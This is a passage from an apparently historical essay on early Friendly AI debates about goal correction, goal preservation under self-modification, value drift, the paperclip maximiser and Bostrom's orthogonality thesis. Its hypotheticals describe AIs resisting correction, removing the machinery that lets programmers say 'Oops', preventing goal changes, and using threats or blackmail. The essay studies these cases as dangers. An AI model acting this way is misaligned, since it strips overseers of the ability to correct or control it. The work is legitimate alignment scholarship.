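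That qualification restores much of the importance Yudkowsky had denied to content. Before the AI can learn from anyone, it has to know whom to learn from and what to do when two teachers disagree. Leitl's Nazis could also have answered its questions and given their reasons. Somebody has to give the AI grounds for discounting such teachers, and those grounds are already a view about what is right. Even if content is the smallest part of the work, as Yudkowsky said, it may still include the choices on which everything else depends.

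Future of Life Institute's *friendly ai aligning goals* (2017) still splits the problem into three parts. The first two, making AI learn our goals and making it adopt them, correspond closely to acquisition and structure. In the early debates, Goertzel, who was designing his own AI, objected that Yudkowsky's approach meant creating an artificial hierarchy of values. He preferred to instil values through both programming and experience. Yudkowsky's AI would also learn from experience, but it would rank everything it learned under a single supergoal, which Yudkowsky thought made a design cleaner.

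### Goals that can be mistaken

Zero Powers returned to the subject in February 2002. He argued that nobody could impose friendliness on a superior mind, and gave human evolution as a precedent. People evolved a desire for sex because it led them to have children, but they became clever enough to invent contraception. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had told us to do certain things "without telling us why". People had evolved to want sex for its own sake, so they felt no loss when they separated it from reproduction. He took this as a reason to explain to an AI what its goals were for.

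He also conceded that the distinction between supergoals and subgoals clarified the question without resolving it. He feared that a plain causal goal system would keep its supergoals absolutely and forever, even where any human would call them stupid, because it would judge every proposed change by the goals it already had. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its present goals as an approximation, held with some degree of probability, to something else that they were meant to describe, which he called the referent. Then a programmer could say "Oops", and the AI would understand that its supergoal was mistaken.

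Some invented figures illustrate this. The traffic AI has learned that its programmers want the fewest possible accidents, and it notices that closing every road would prevent them all. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they meant exactly what they said, in which case closing the roads is worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance that they meant people to travel safely, in which case it is worth −20. Leaving the roads open is worth 0. The expected value of closing them is therefore 7 minus 6, or +1. If the AI asks first, and closes the roads only if the programmers really meant that, the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or +7, so it chooses to ask. When they say "Oops" and the chance that they meant safe travel rises to 95 per cent, the expected value of closing the roads falls to −18.5, and the AI leaves them open.

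If the same machine instead had a fixed goal of having as few accidents as possible, and no doubt about that goal, it would not treat its programmers' "Oops" as evidence about what to aim at. Like the machine with doubts, it would correctly update its predictions when it heard the word. It would predict that the programmers were about to interfere and that there would be more accidents if they succeeded, so it would have a reason to stop them.

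In 1999, Yudkowsky relied on an AI's intelligence to make it act on what it learned about value. In the later design, the programmers build the AI to do this.

They still have to say what the goals approximate. In September 2000, Yudkowsky had described a "Friendliness Seeker", an AI that starts somewhere in the range of friendly minds and tries to stay there however its architecture changes, and he asked what could push it out of that range. Matt Gingell replied that one would have to ground the notion of that range somehow. This gets harder as the machine learns, because the words in its goals may come to cover different things. For example, a machine that cares about humans may meet a person who has moved her mind into a computer, and even if it learns every fact about her, it will still have to decide whether she counts as human.

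Bostrom could say that the referent is the machine's real fundamental value, and that its stated goals were only beliefs about how to satisfy it. Yudkowsky's AI would then be revising its beliefs about its supergoal, never the supergoal itself. The machine behaves the same under either description, but its behavior does depend on what the referent is. If it is trying to do what its programmers meant, it will treat their "Oops" as close to decisive. If it is trying to do what is objectively right, it may listen to them carefully and conclude that they are the ones who are mistaken.

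## Would the goals survive if the mind redesigned itself?

An AI that can redesign itself can change its goals and whatever allows people to correct them. An AI that listens when its programmers say "Oops" must therefore still listen after it has rewritten itself. On 26 February 1999, during his argument with Bostrom about fundamental values, Yudkowsky had considered what such a redesign might do to an AI's goals.

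### Two AIs and one redesign

In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky imagined that he and Bostrom had each designed an AI, and that the designs differed in one respect. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximising joy. It has no record of a reason for this goal, and it either cannot check goals for reasons or does not check initial ones. Yudkowsky's AI has an Interim Goal System, so it has to work out a provisional goal for itself. To keep the comparison fair, he supposed that his AI also favours pleasure over pain, because it thinks pleasure is more likely to be good.

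Both AIs have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". Yudkowsky's AI holds these as probable rules with reasons attached, while Bostrom's holds them as certainties, as further initial goals, or in special code. At first the two AIs make practically the same choices but would explain them differently.

Then each AI finds a better way to store its goals. Yudkowsky had realised that day that a goal could be regarded as a stored result of reasoning. A woman who works out that she will need milk for breakfast may write "milk" on a list so that she needn't think it through again in the shop. The list is quick to use but crude, and she can't tell from it what to do if the shop has only cream. Yudkowsky thought an AI would notice that its goal system was crude in the same way and replace the system early on with something more flexible. This would have completely surprised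 him a week before, so neither programmer in his story has prepared for it.

If Yudkowsky's AI redesigns itself without thinking the change through, it loses the reasoning that gave it something to do and shuts down. If it does think the change through, it first rewrites that reasoning in the new form, then continues much as before, perhaps with a few minor priorities changed.

Bostrom's AI may do worse, because it may see that nothing supports the goal of joy, conclude that the goal is a by-product of the old, clumsy storage, and drop it. If it also has standing orders to act, it will probably keep running, and the new system may then assemble some purpose from whatever the AI happens to know, though nobody chose that knowledge to supply a purpose. Yudkowsky wrote, "Lord knows what BAI will do", using BAI to mean Bostrom's AI.

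He claimed four advantages for his own design:

- Its goals are spread through its knowledge and its methods of reasoning, so if it loses one expression of a goal, the rest can rebuild it.
- Each goal rests on a chain of simpler reasons, which an AI can handle more easily than one complicated thing it cannot see into.
- It has no special class of goals for which the rest of the design must make exceptions.
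- Its precautions are thoughts and not procedures, and a thought survives a move to a new architecture better than the machinery that does the thinking.

Knowing the reason for a goal might help a mind recover a goal it has lost. A woman who loses her shopping list can write it again if she remembers the breakfast she was shopping for. But if she learns that breakfast is cancelled, she takes milk off the list. Similarly, an AI that holds "Don't harm humans" for a reason may abandon it if it decides the reason is mistaken.

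Yudkowsky also overstated how hard it would be for Bostrom's AI to keep its goal. He wrote that initial goals cannot be translated into the new system, but he didn't explain why the AI couldn't write "prefer whatever brings more joy" there too. He also didn't consider an AI that asks, before redesigning itself, how much joy there will be if it leaves that goal behind. The evening before Yudkowsky's post, Bostrom had asked by what standard a machine would improve its goal system. This machine's standard is joy, and the redesign in Yudkowsky's story is a disaster by that standard.

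Yudkowsky admitted that if either of them had made even a vague attempt to do his job right, the AI would have "screamed for advice" before touching its goals. But two days later he told Bostrom that people would not understand what a half-grown seed AI was doing. He said it would have a special sense for program code, and a person inspecting its work would be like a blind man trying to understand a painting pixel by pixel. If that is right, its programmers could still tell the AI what they had wanted, but they could not tell it whether its new design would achieve that.

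### Judging a successor by present goals

If Bostrom's RatioBot could replace the numbers on its list, it would leave them alone, because it would judge the replacement by its current list. An AI that uses its present goals to choose between possible successors will likewise reject one that would pursue different goals.

Suppose an AI wants people to feel joy and can choose between two new designs for itself. Successor A would plan three times as well and keep the same goal. Successor B would plan ten times as well, but its goal would be to play machine-made recordings of laughter in empty rooms.

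| Choice | Joy it would produce | Recordings it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0 |
| Successor A | 300 | 0 |
| Successor B | 0 | 1,000 |

The AI judges by the middle column, so it chooses A. B is far more capable, but that doesn't matter to an AI that wants joy. If B already existed and had the same choice, it would judge by the right-hand column and stay as it was.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early argument that almost all sufficiently advanced AIs will protect their goals from change unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). The transcript of his March 2008 talk on the paper in Memphis, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), includes the example of an AI that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against its original goals. An AI therefore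 does best to "maximize your utility, not some other utility", where utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is.

Omohundro also pointed out that self-modification has lasting effects, so an AI would benefit from a faster algorithm for ever but could also be harmed for ever by a slightly wrong goal. He therefore expected an AI to study itself in detail before changing anything, and to state clearly any goals that its makers had left implicit in its code. By this account, Bostrom's AI would have made its goal of joy explicit before it changed the system that stored it.

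He allowed three exceptions. An AI whose goal is for its own stored goal to read zero will overwrite it. An AI whose goal takes up a great deal of memory might delete parts it never expects to need. And an AI in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, because they might not believe a mere threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this last case to bargaining, promises and blackmail, and suggests that AIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same goals. In all these cases the AI changes its goal because this serves its current goal. But the new goal may outlast its purpose. If the threat fails and the enemy attacks anyway, the AI will want revenge even when taking it helps nobody.

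### What the argument needs from the AI

The argument works only for an AI that foresees how a redesign would change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three kinds of agent. The hedonistic agent judges each future by the goals it will have by then, so it would choose successor B, which will be delighted with its thousand recordings. The ignorant agent judges by its present goals but doesn't realise that a redesign will change how it acts. It expects 100 units of joy whatever it chooses, so it may become B by accident. The realistic agent foresees the change and judges it by its present goals, so it chooses A.

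They illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its own goal, so that every outcome gets the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent types the command, and from then on it only has to make sure that nobody reverses the change. The realistic agent doesn't type it, because it foresees that it would win fewer games afterwards. This result covers only changes to the goal and doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the program that reports who has won.

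Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original goal. They also prove that every later version of such an agent will act as well as possible by that goal, even when it has to break ties between equally good options. But they assume that the agent already makes the best possible choices, while a seed AI redesigns itself because its choices are not yet the best possible.

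Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. A student who no longer wants to be a doctor isn't irrational to skip the medical examination. The AI in the table, however, still wants joy when it chooses, and it can see that B will produce none. If its designers made it pick whatever it predicts will bring the most joy, it will pick A, whether or not rationality demands this. Their objection is stronger against the view that a machine will guard its goals simply because it is intelligent. Intelligence helps a machine foresee what a successor will do, but its design determines which goals it uses to judge the successor's behavior.

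### Prediction, translation and coherence

Even a realistic agent can lose its goals if it mispredicts its successor. An AI cannot work out everything a more intelligent successor will do, just as a chess program cannot work out every move of a better player, because if it could, it would already play as well. The AI has to trust its successor on more general grounds, such as a proof about the successor's design. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on how an agent might justify this trust, and reports that the formal results on goal preservation are conditional and concern idealised agents.

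An AI may also gamble with its goals knowingly. Suppose it must choose between two successors. Successor A would certainly produce 300 units of joy, while successor B would produce 1,000 if it turned out to want joy and none otherwise. An AI that wants as much joy as possible on average will choose B if it thinks there is a 31 per cent chance that B will want joy, because B would then produce 310 units on average. It has judged the redesign correctly by its present goal, yet there is a 69 per cent chance that this goal will be gone. The people who depend on the AI might prefer the certain 300 units.

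The AI also has to express its old goal in the terms its successor will think in. Suppose its model of people includes a single quantity called joy, but its successor will understand brains in far more detail and find that no single quantity matches it. Some brain activity goes with contentment, some with excitement, and some with wanting more of something without enjoying it. The AI has to decide which of these count as joy. It can't just pick the answer that would lead to the most joy, because it would first need to know what counts as joy.

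*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) extends this difficulty to the tests a system would use to recognise a later version as a continuation of itself. A system that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite those tests. A successor may pass every test it has and still want something an earlier version would have rejected, because a version in between changed the tests. Designers could forbid the system to change the tests, but then it could not improve them either, and the concepts the designers used to write them may no longer fit the system.

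Finally, the AI needs goals that don't contradict one another. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person can drive in circles for ever, using up petrol, and think each move an improvement. He expected self-improving AIs to look for inconsistencies like this and remove them. But giving up any one of the three preferences would remove this one. Giving up the preference for Chicago over Memphis leaves Memphis as the favourite, and giving up one of the others leaves New York or Chicago. Each repair keeps two of the three original preferences, so those preferences don't determine which repair the AI should choose or what it will want most afterwards.

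In a September 2000 post, *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had described another way an AI's goals might change. He observed that an AI spends nearly all its time on tasks that have little to do with its supergoal. The best way to play chess, for example, is much the same whether the player is friendly or hostile. The AI will therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals, while Friendliness stays "crystalline and brittle" at the top. He asked whether later versions of the AI might then give priority to the subgoals. Similarly, a charity can become very good at raising money and gradually neglect its original purpose.

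### Goertzel's doubts

Goertzel thought such arguments could not settle whether an AI's goals would last. He was designing an AI called Novamente, and in March 2002 he sent the SL4 list a draft section of a book about it. In *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) he explained that Novamente's goals form a network, and that the design does not place any goal above the others. To make it behave like Yudkowsky's AI, its programmers would constantly feed activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. They would also encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of that one.

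Goertzel understood Yudkowsky to argue that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself to be more Friendly, so the result will very probably be Friendly. Goertzel asked what would happen if the AI made a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would use that poorer judgement to guide the next redesign, which might make its judgement even worse.

Suppose each redesign removes 1 per cent of the AI's remaining ability to tell Friendly acts from unfriendly ones. After 100 redesigns, it has about 37 per cent of the original ability left. The AI could catch the loss early if it could check every new version against its original judgement, but a mind with impaired judgement may not know how it would originally have judged.

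Goertzel also doubted that giving the AI a second goal of never changing its idea of Friendliness would help much. In his view, every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its links with all the others. An AI that revised what it thinks about pain, consent and death could come to mean something else by "harm", even if it left the word itself untouched. Goertzel thought that perhaps only constant contact with friendly people would keep a mind like Novamente close to a human idea of Friendliness, because people who spend a lot of time together tend to keep using words in the same way. He added that this was not certain to work. An AI that is much more persuasive than its companions may change their idea of Friendliness more than they stabilize its own.

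In an essay that May, Goertzel wrote that nobody had a framework for estimating how likely an AI was to lose its goals as it modified itself. He guessed that the chance was "extremely high" and that Yudkowsky would consider it fairly low. He believed that complex minds tend to develop a structure with the most abstract ideas at the top. He thought being good to humans was too specific for that position, so he expected self-modification to overturn any design that put it there. He admitted that this view of minds was only a hypothesis.

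If he was right, a broader value such as valuing life might last longer, but it would protect people less, because the more general a value is, the more easily an AI can keep it while doing something that the people who chose it would hate. In the same essay, Goertzel observed that for an AI with that basic value, "value human life" might be only a derived rule, with a status like the one "value cows" has for people.

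The argument continued on SL4, where Yudkowsky quoted and answered a message from Goertzel on 3 May. Goertzel compared their reasoning about goals to early arguments about the stability of the weather, which were popular until people learned of Edward Lorenz's work on chaos. Lorenz had shown that tiny differences in starting conditions can grow until a forecast is useless. Goertzel suspected that the real study of goal stability would begin only when researchers had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on.

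Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, because weather doesn't make choices. He wrote that if someone inspects the finished AI and sees only a complicated system following its own dynamics, rather than a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself, then its makers have "screwed up the job completely". In his view, anyone who regards self-improvement as random drift will miss the forces that make it more than drift.

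Yudkowsky was right that a complicated system doesn't have to drift. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the tilt of the earth matters more than all the small disturbances. An AI's efforts to stay Friendly might similarly outweigh other influences. But the tilt of the earth doesn't depend on the weather, whereas the AI's efforts depend on its idea of Friendliness, which Goertzel feared would drift. Yudkowsky's reply describes what a successful design would look like, but doesn't show how an AI would notice an error in its own standard.

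Goertzel's experiments might not have settled the question either, because a goal that stayed fixed in an AI as clever as a chimpanzee could still change in one clever enough to understand and rewrite it. Researchers no longer have to rely on argument alone. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several statistical signals to detect drift in systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and penalises changes that break set constraints. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites *SAHOO* as evidence that alignment can shift even over a limited series of updates, and describes longer series as an open question.

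### Goals that last too well

Hibbard met the opposite objection in December 2002. He wanted machines to learn their behaviour by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky told him that a simple system of this kind "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. At first, parts of the system adjust its goals in response to events. The system then removes those parts, because any such adjustment would make things worse by the standard of its current goals.

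Omohundro later made the same argument. Yudkowsky meant it as a warning, but Hibbard thought it was good news, because a machine that values human happiness would refuse changes that made it care less. He told Yudkowsky to ask any sane mother whether she would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. He also found it interesting that Goertzel had raised the opposite worry, that the values might drift. Hibbard thought no mind could do without the parts that learn, because reinforcement is too fundamental to how brains work.

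The last point conflates learning how the world works, which any machine must keep doing, with learning what to want, which it could stop doing. The mother is a good example, but people chose it because they approve of her love. A man devoted to a family feud might likewise refuse a treatment that would end his hatred, because he would then no longer avenge his brother.

Yudkowsky asked Hibbard how his design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical mistake and happiness was not what people really wanted. Hibbard answered that getting what he wants makes him happy. He agreed that recovering from failure was a major problem for any design, and wanted people to approach the most powerful machines slowly and carefully. That would give them time to notice a mistake, though the machine would still have reason to resist correction.

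*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists both dangers among ways to wipe out the human species. One way is to build a system that improves itself without keeping any fixed aim, for instance by directed evolution. Another is to build one that keeps its aim perfectly when the aim doesn't do what its programmer thinks it does. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and the better it preserved its goal, the more certain this would be. By then Yudkowsky thought that keeping an aim fixed through self-modification was "relatively straightforward" in theory, and that the hard part was finding an aim that would not kill everybody. Twenty-two years later, the survey's description of the formal results suggests that he was too optimistic about keeping an aim fixed.

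The proof by Everitt and colleagues has the same two sides. If the designers of a realistic agent specify its goal wrongly and later try to change it, the agent will resist. If they let its goal develop as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns what to value. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar conflict in systems that edit their own learning. An edit may improve a system's short-term performance while making later corrections less effective.

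The traffic AI regards its goals as possibly mistaken, so it has a reason to keep whatever lets it hear its programmers say "Oops". In the invented figures used earlier, closing every road is worth +10 if the programmers really wanted that, so asking them is worth 0.5 when the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they did. Suppose that keeping the machinery for asking uses resources worth 0.05. The AI will keep it at that stage, but if the chance falls to one in a thousand, asking is worth only 0.01, and the AI will remove the machinery at its next redesign to save resources. After that, nobody will be able to tell the AI if it became so sure by mistake.

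## How did the separation become an argument that smarter agents need not have better values?

An AI that is sure of its goals, and has removed the machinery for questioning them, will keep those goals whether they are good or bad. In 1998 Yudkowsky had told programmers to keep their own values out of the machine and let it look for the right ones. By 2004 he thought that designers had to choose a good aim for a superintelligence and build it in. Bostrom had less to change, because he had already separated a superintelligence's intelligence from its motives in his posts to the Extropians. In 2012 he turned that separation into a general thesis.

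### Bostrom's early posts

About six weeks after Yudkowsky proposed his "Interim Meaning of Life", Bostrom (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, asked the Extropians to imagine a superintelligence that understands its own workings and can rewire them as it likes. Suppose its makers promise it pleasure for solving a hard physics problem. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, it will skip the physics and switch the pleasure on directly. Bostrom proposed giving it an ultimate goal outside itself, in this case solving the problem. It would then have no reason to make itself feel pleased, or to make itself believe that it had found the solution, because neither would solve the problem.

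In the same post, Bostrom doubted the popular idea that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits. They might do so if someone built them to cherish such things, but a mind that can attach pleasure to any activity could just as well attach it to a useful one. He allowed that there might be subtle answers to this. He only wanted to warn against assuming that the laws of human psychology would carry over to superintelligences.

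He did not mention morality in that post, but he extended the point to morality in December 1998, in the message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and rejected. He stated the separation long after Hume but well before Yudkowsky accepted it. Someone may have stated it before him in the Extropians' private messages.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008, where he calls his earlier selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he traces the flaw in his early reasoning to an unexamined assumption that "right" means the same as "universally compelling", where a universally compelling argument is one that would move any mind. Neither implies the other. Cruelty might be wrong even if some minds could hear every argument against it and remain unmoved. And if a certain argument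 made every reasoning machine start counting its own components, because of some quirk they all shared, that would not show that counting components is good.

His doubts began in 2000, he recalls, with the thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Under his theory this was no objection, because if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one, which would hinder the right outcome if life did turn out to have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. So he started to work out a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic.

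What Yudkowsky wrote at the time fits this account. On 6 September 2000, he told Zero Powers that an objective morality would displace the programmers' suggestions, which would therefore matter only if no such morality existed. He added that his own goals covered both cases, and that he would try to share his calm about the question with the AI.

Yudkowsky's account is less reliable about where the doubt came from. He describes it as "one tiny lonely thought", but other people had raised much the same doubt with him. In December 1998 Bostrom told him that people would want the machines to be kind to them "whether it's moral or not". In March 1999 Fabulich wrote that he would be right not to support the project if value differs from one agent to another. Yudkowsky may have forgotten these exchanges, or the point may have struck him only when it concerned someone he felt he owed something.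 He also conceded less than Bostrom had asked. In 2000 he was ready to protect people's preferences if there was no objective morality, whereas Bostrom would have protected human survival even if the outcome was somewhat worse morally.

According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky still saw Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life had no meaning. This fallback made it easier for him to doubt his main plan, because he could admit a 10 per cent, and later a 20 per cent, chance of being wrong without feeling that all was lost. It also let him avoid rethinking his strategy. He had assumed, when he formed it, that progress towards superintelligence could do no harm. Although he had since dropped that assumption, he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. Even in 2002 he wasn't certain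 that his 1997 plan would have failed.

### The optimiser and the old design

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky credits the final break to a science-fiction story he never finished. In the story, a physical effect forced certain outcomes by constraining the events that led up to them. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it confined the future to a narrow range of possibilities. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimisation process.

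The new term mattered to him because the word "goal" had always brought a person to mind. People imagine that an agent with a goal will ask whether the goal is wise, or realise that its programmers meant something else, but they don't expect either from a physical effect. He now pictured an AI as a model that connects possible actions with outcomes, together with a utility function that scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future.

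Bostrom's RatioBot of March 1999 had the same two parts, a simulator and a list of values. Yudkowsky had therefore seen this design some years before it persuaded him. The design shows that an intelligent machine could pursue whatever values its makers or an accident had given it, but not that every intelligent machine must have a separate part for its values.

He also now concluded that his own early design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and would have wiped out humanity for nothing. The derivation of February 1999 makes this plausible, because the AI it describes knows that some goal G matters but not what G is. It therefore has reason to collect whatever would help with most goals, and if it never identifies G, it never stops collecting.

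The date of the break is uncertain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which appeared on 25 September 2008 according to a later reposting, *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the years. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes him looking back on the 1997 proposal in late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series edited by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the last step to 2003. A commenter who had followed events thought most of it happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and remembered feeling relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001", though version 1.0 dates from June 2001. Yudkowsky's own writings from the time narrow the date a little. In his April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he still thought that superintelligence probably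 brought goodness with it. By December 2002 he was asking Hibbard how a machine would recover if its programmers had chosen the wrong goal.

### What replaced objective morality

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition.

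In a harder case, Fred says he must kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI would work out everyone's volition and act where these volitions strongly agree, though a muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might yield to a clear and strong one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also be more willing to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists.

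The proposal keeps part of his 1998 view, since the AI still looks for what a better-informed mind would conclude rather than relying on people's present opinions. But that conclusion must now develop from what people already care about, and the AI looks for it only because programmers built it to. A superintelligence without that procedure could still predict that Fred would regret the murder, but use the prediction for some other purpose.

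The programmers also have to decide how to extrapolate. Fred wants to kill and also wants to be free of hatred, and a procedure that strengthened the first wish and weakened the second would produce a different Fred. Yudkowsky wanted to settle such questions by using people's own wishes about which of their desires should count, but the programmers must still choose which wishes to consult first.

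### The paperclip maximiser

In the same text, Yudkowsky remarks that Fred, from a remote island, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but would still not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips. The paperclip example was then about a year old. Its earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians on 11 March 2003, where he refers in passing to an intelligence devoted to making paperclips without end. The community wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* also credits him with the example.

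Many people know the paperclip example from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which was online by that August. One bibliography dates the paper to 2006, which would wrongly place it after Yudkowsky's essay. Bostrom uses the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he writes, but a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no wish to rebel. It might instead want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change that goal. He imagines it turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

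The willing servant and the paperclip maker illustrate the same point, though people remember only the second. If motives do not come with intelligence, neither do resentment and ambition. In his abstract, Bostrom grants that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but he leaves its original motives to its designers. He had said almost the same in December 1998.

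Paperclips make a good example because nobody objects to them. The machine does harm because it wants to make paperclips without limit, and people are made of material it can use. It does not hate anyone or misunderstand physics or people. A machine that wanted only a thousand paperclips, or as many as it could make without hurting anyone, would be far less alarming, so the example depends on the goal having no such limits as well as on its strangeness.

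People also disagree about how the machine got its goal. Many readers assume that a factory owner told it to make paperclips and forgot to say when to stop. According to the *paperclip maximizer* entry, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case where people gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The brief remark of March 2003 does not explain where the goal came from, so it can't confirm either reading. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example of 2004 is closer to the lesson he later described, because the AI in it picks up its goal during training. Better instructions might prevent the factory owner's mistake, but they would not help if training can produce a goal that nobody wrote down.

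### The space of possible minds

In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky described old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) quotes the passage. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman that any observer would notice, without asking whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky had once thought of rightness in a similar way, as a property of an action that would attract any mind intelligent enough to see it.

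Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. An alien would probably be further away, though evolution would still have given it some concern for food, injury or offspring, and perhaps for its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An AI need not care about any of these for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that it might instead care about, for example, calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

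Yudkowsky added a counting argument in another 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. There are about two to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind with a trillion bits of information. Each of those minds could disprove a claim that all minds have some property, or prove a claim that at least one does. So the claim that all sufficiently intelligent minds are good would have to hold for a vast number of possible minds.

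The number of possible minds does not by itself show that some highly intelligent minds lack good values. There are infinitely many even numbers above two, but none is prime, because all are divisible by two. A philosopher might claim that intelligence and goodness are connected in the same way, because high intelligence includes a grasp of the good, and grasping the good moves a mind to pursue it. She still needs to prove that connection, and to refute her, her opponents need to describe a highly intelligent mind that does not pursue the good.

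### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He asks readers to think of intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other.

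Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be extremely good at planning, for example at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

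The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to how the agent makes decisions, which may require some intelligence. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom says he does not need it. He gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

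- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Suppose that believing theft is wrong always makes a mind somewhat reluctant to steal. A machine that wants paperclips a thousand times more strongly will steal the wire anyway.
- A mind might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- It might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we could call a belief or a desire, and still be very good at steering events towards a result.

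Bostrom makes a similar reply about objective moral facts. Even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would be bound to act on them, an agent could still plan faultlessly while lacking whatever further faculty is needed to understand them fully. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since Bostrom can count any ability that would make a machine good as something other than intelligence. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about fundamental values in 1999. Bostrom's definition makes the meaning of the thesis clear, but it doesn't settle whether planning can reach a superhuman level without the moral faculty. He defines intelligence narrowly for practical reasons, since a machine that fails some philosopher's test of rationality may still be powerful enough to reshape the world.

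"Final goal" also needs a definition that doesn't apply trivially to every agent. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko described a toy universe with two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them for ever. He denied that the program was maximising anything. Another reader, Shane, answered that it maximised a function that gives 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that in this sense every agent trivially maximises something. If so, it would be uninformative to say that intelligence can go with any goal. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, uses a stricter test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. An AI that makes ice cream would pass, because it will look for another freezer when the first one breaks. Roko's program would fail, because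 it would go on issuing the same commands if someone blocked one of its outputs.

### Armstrong's defence

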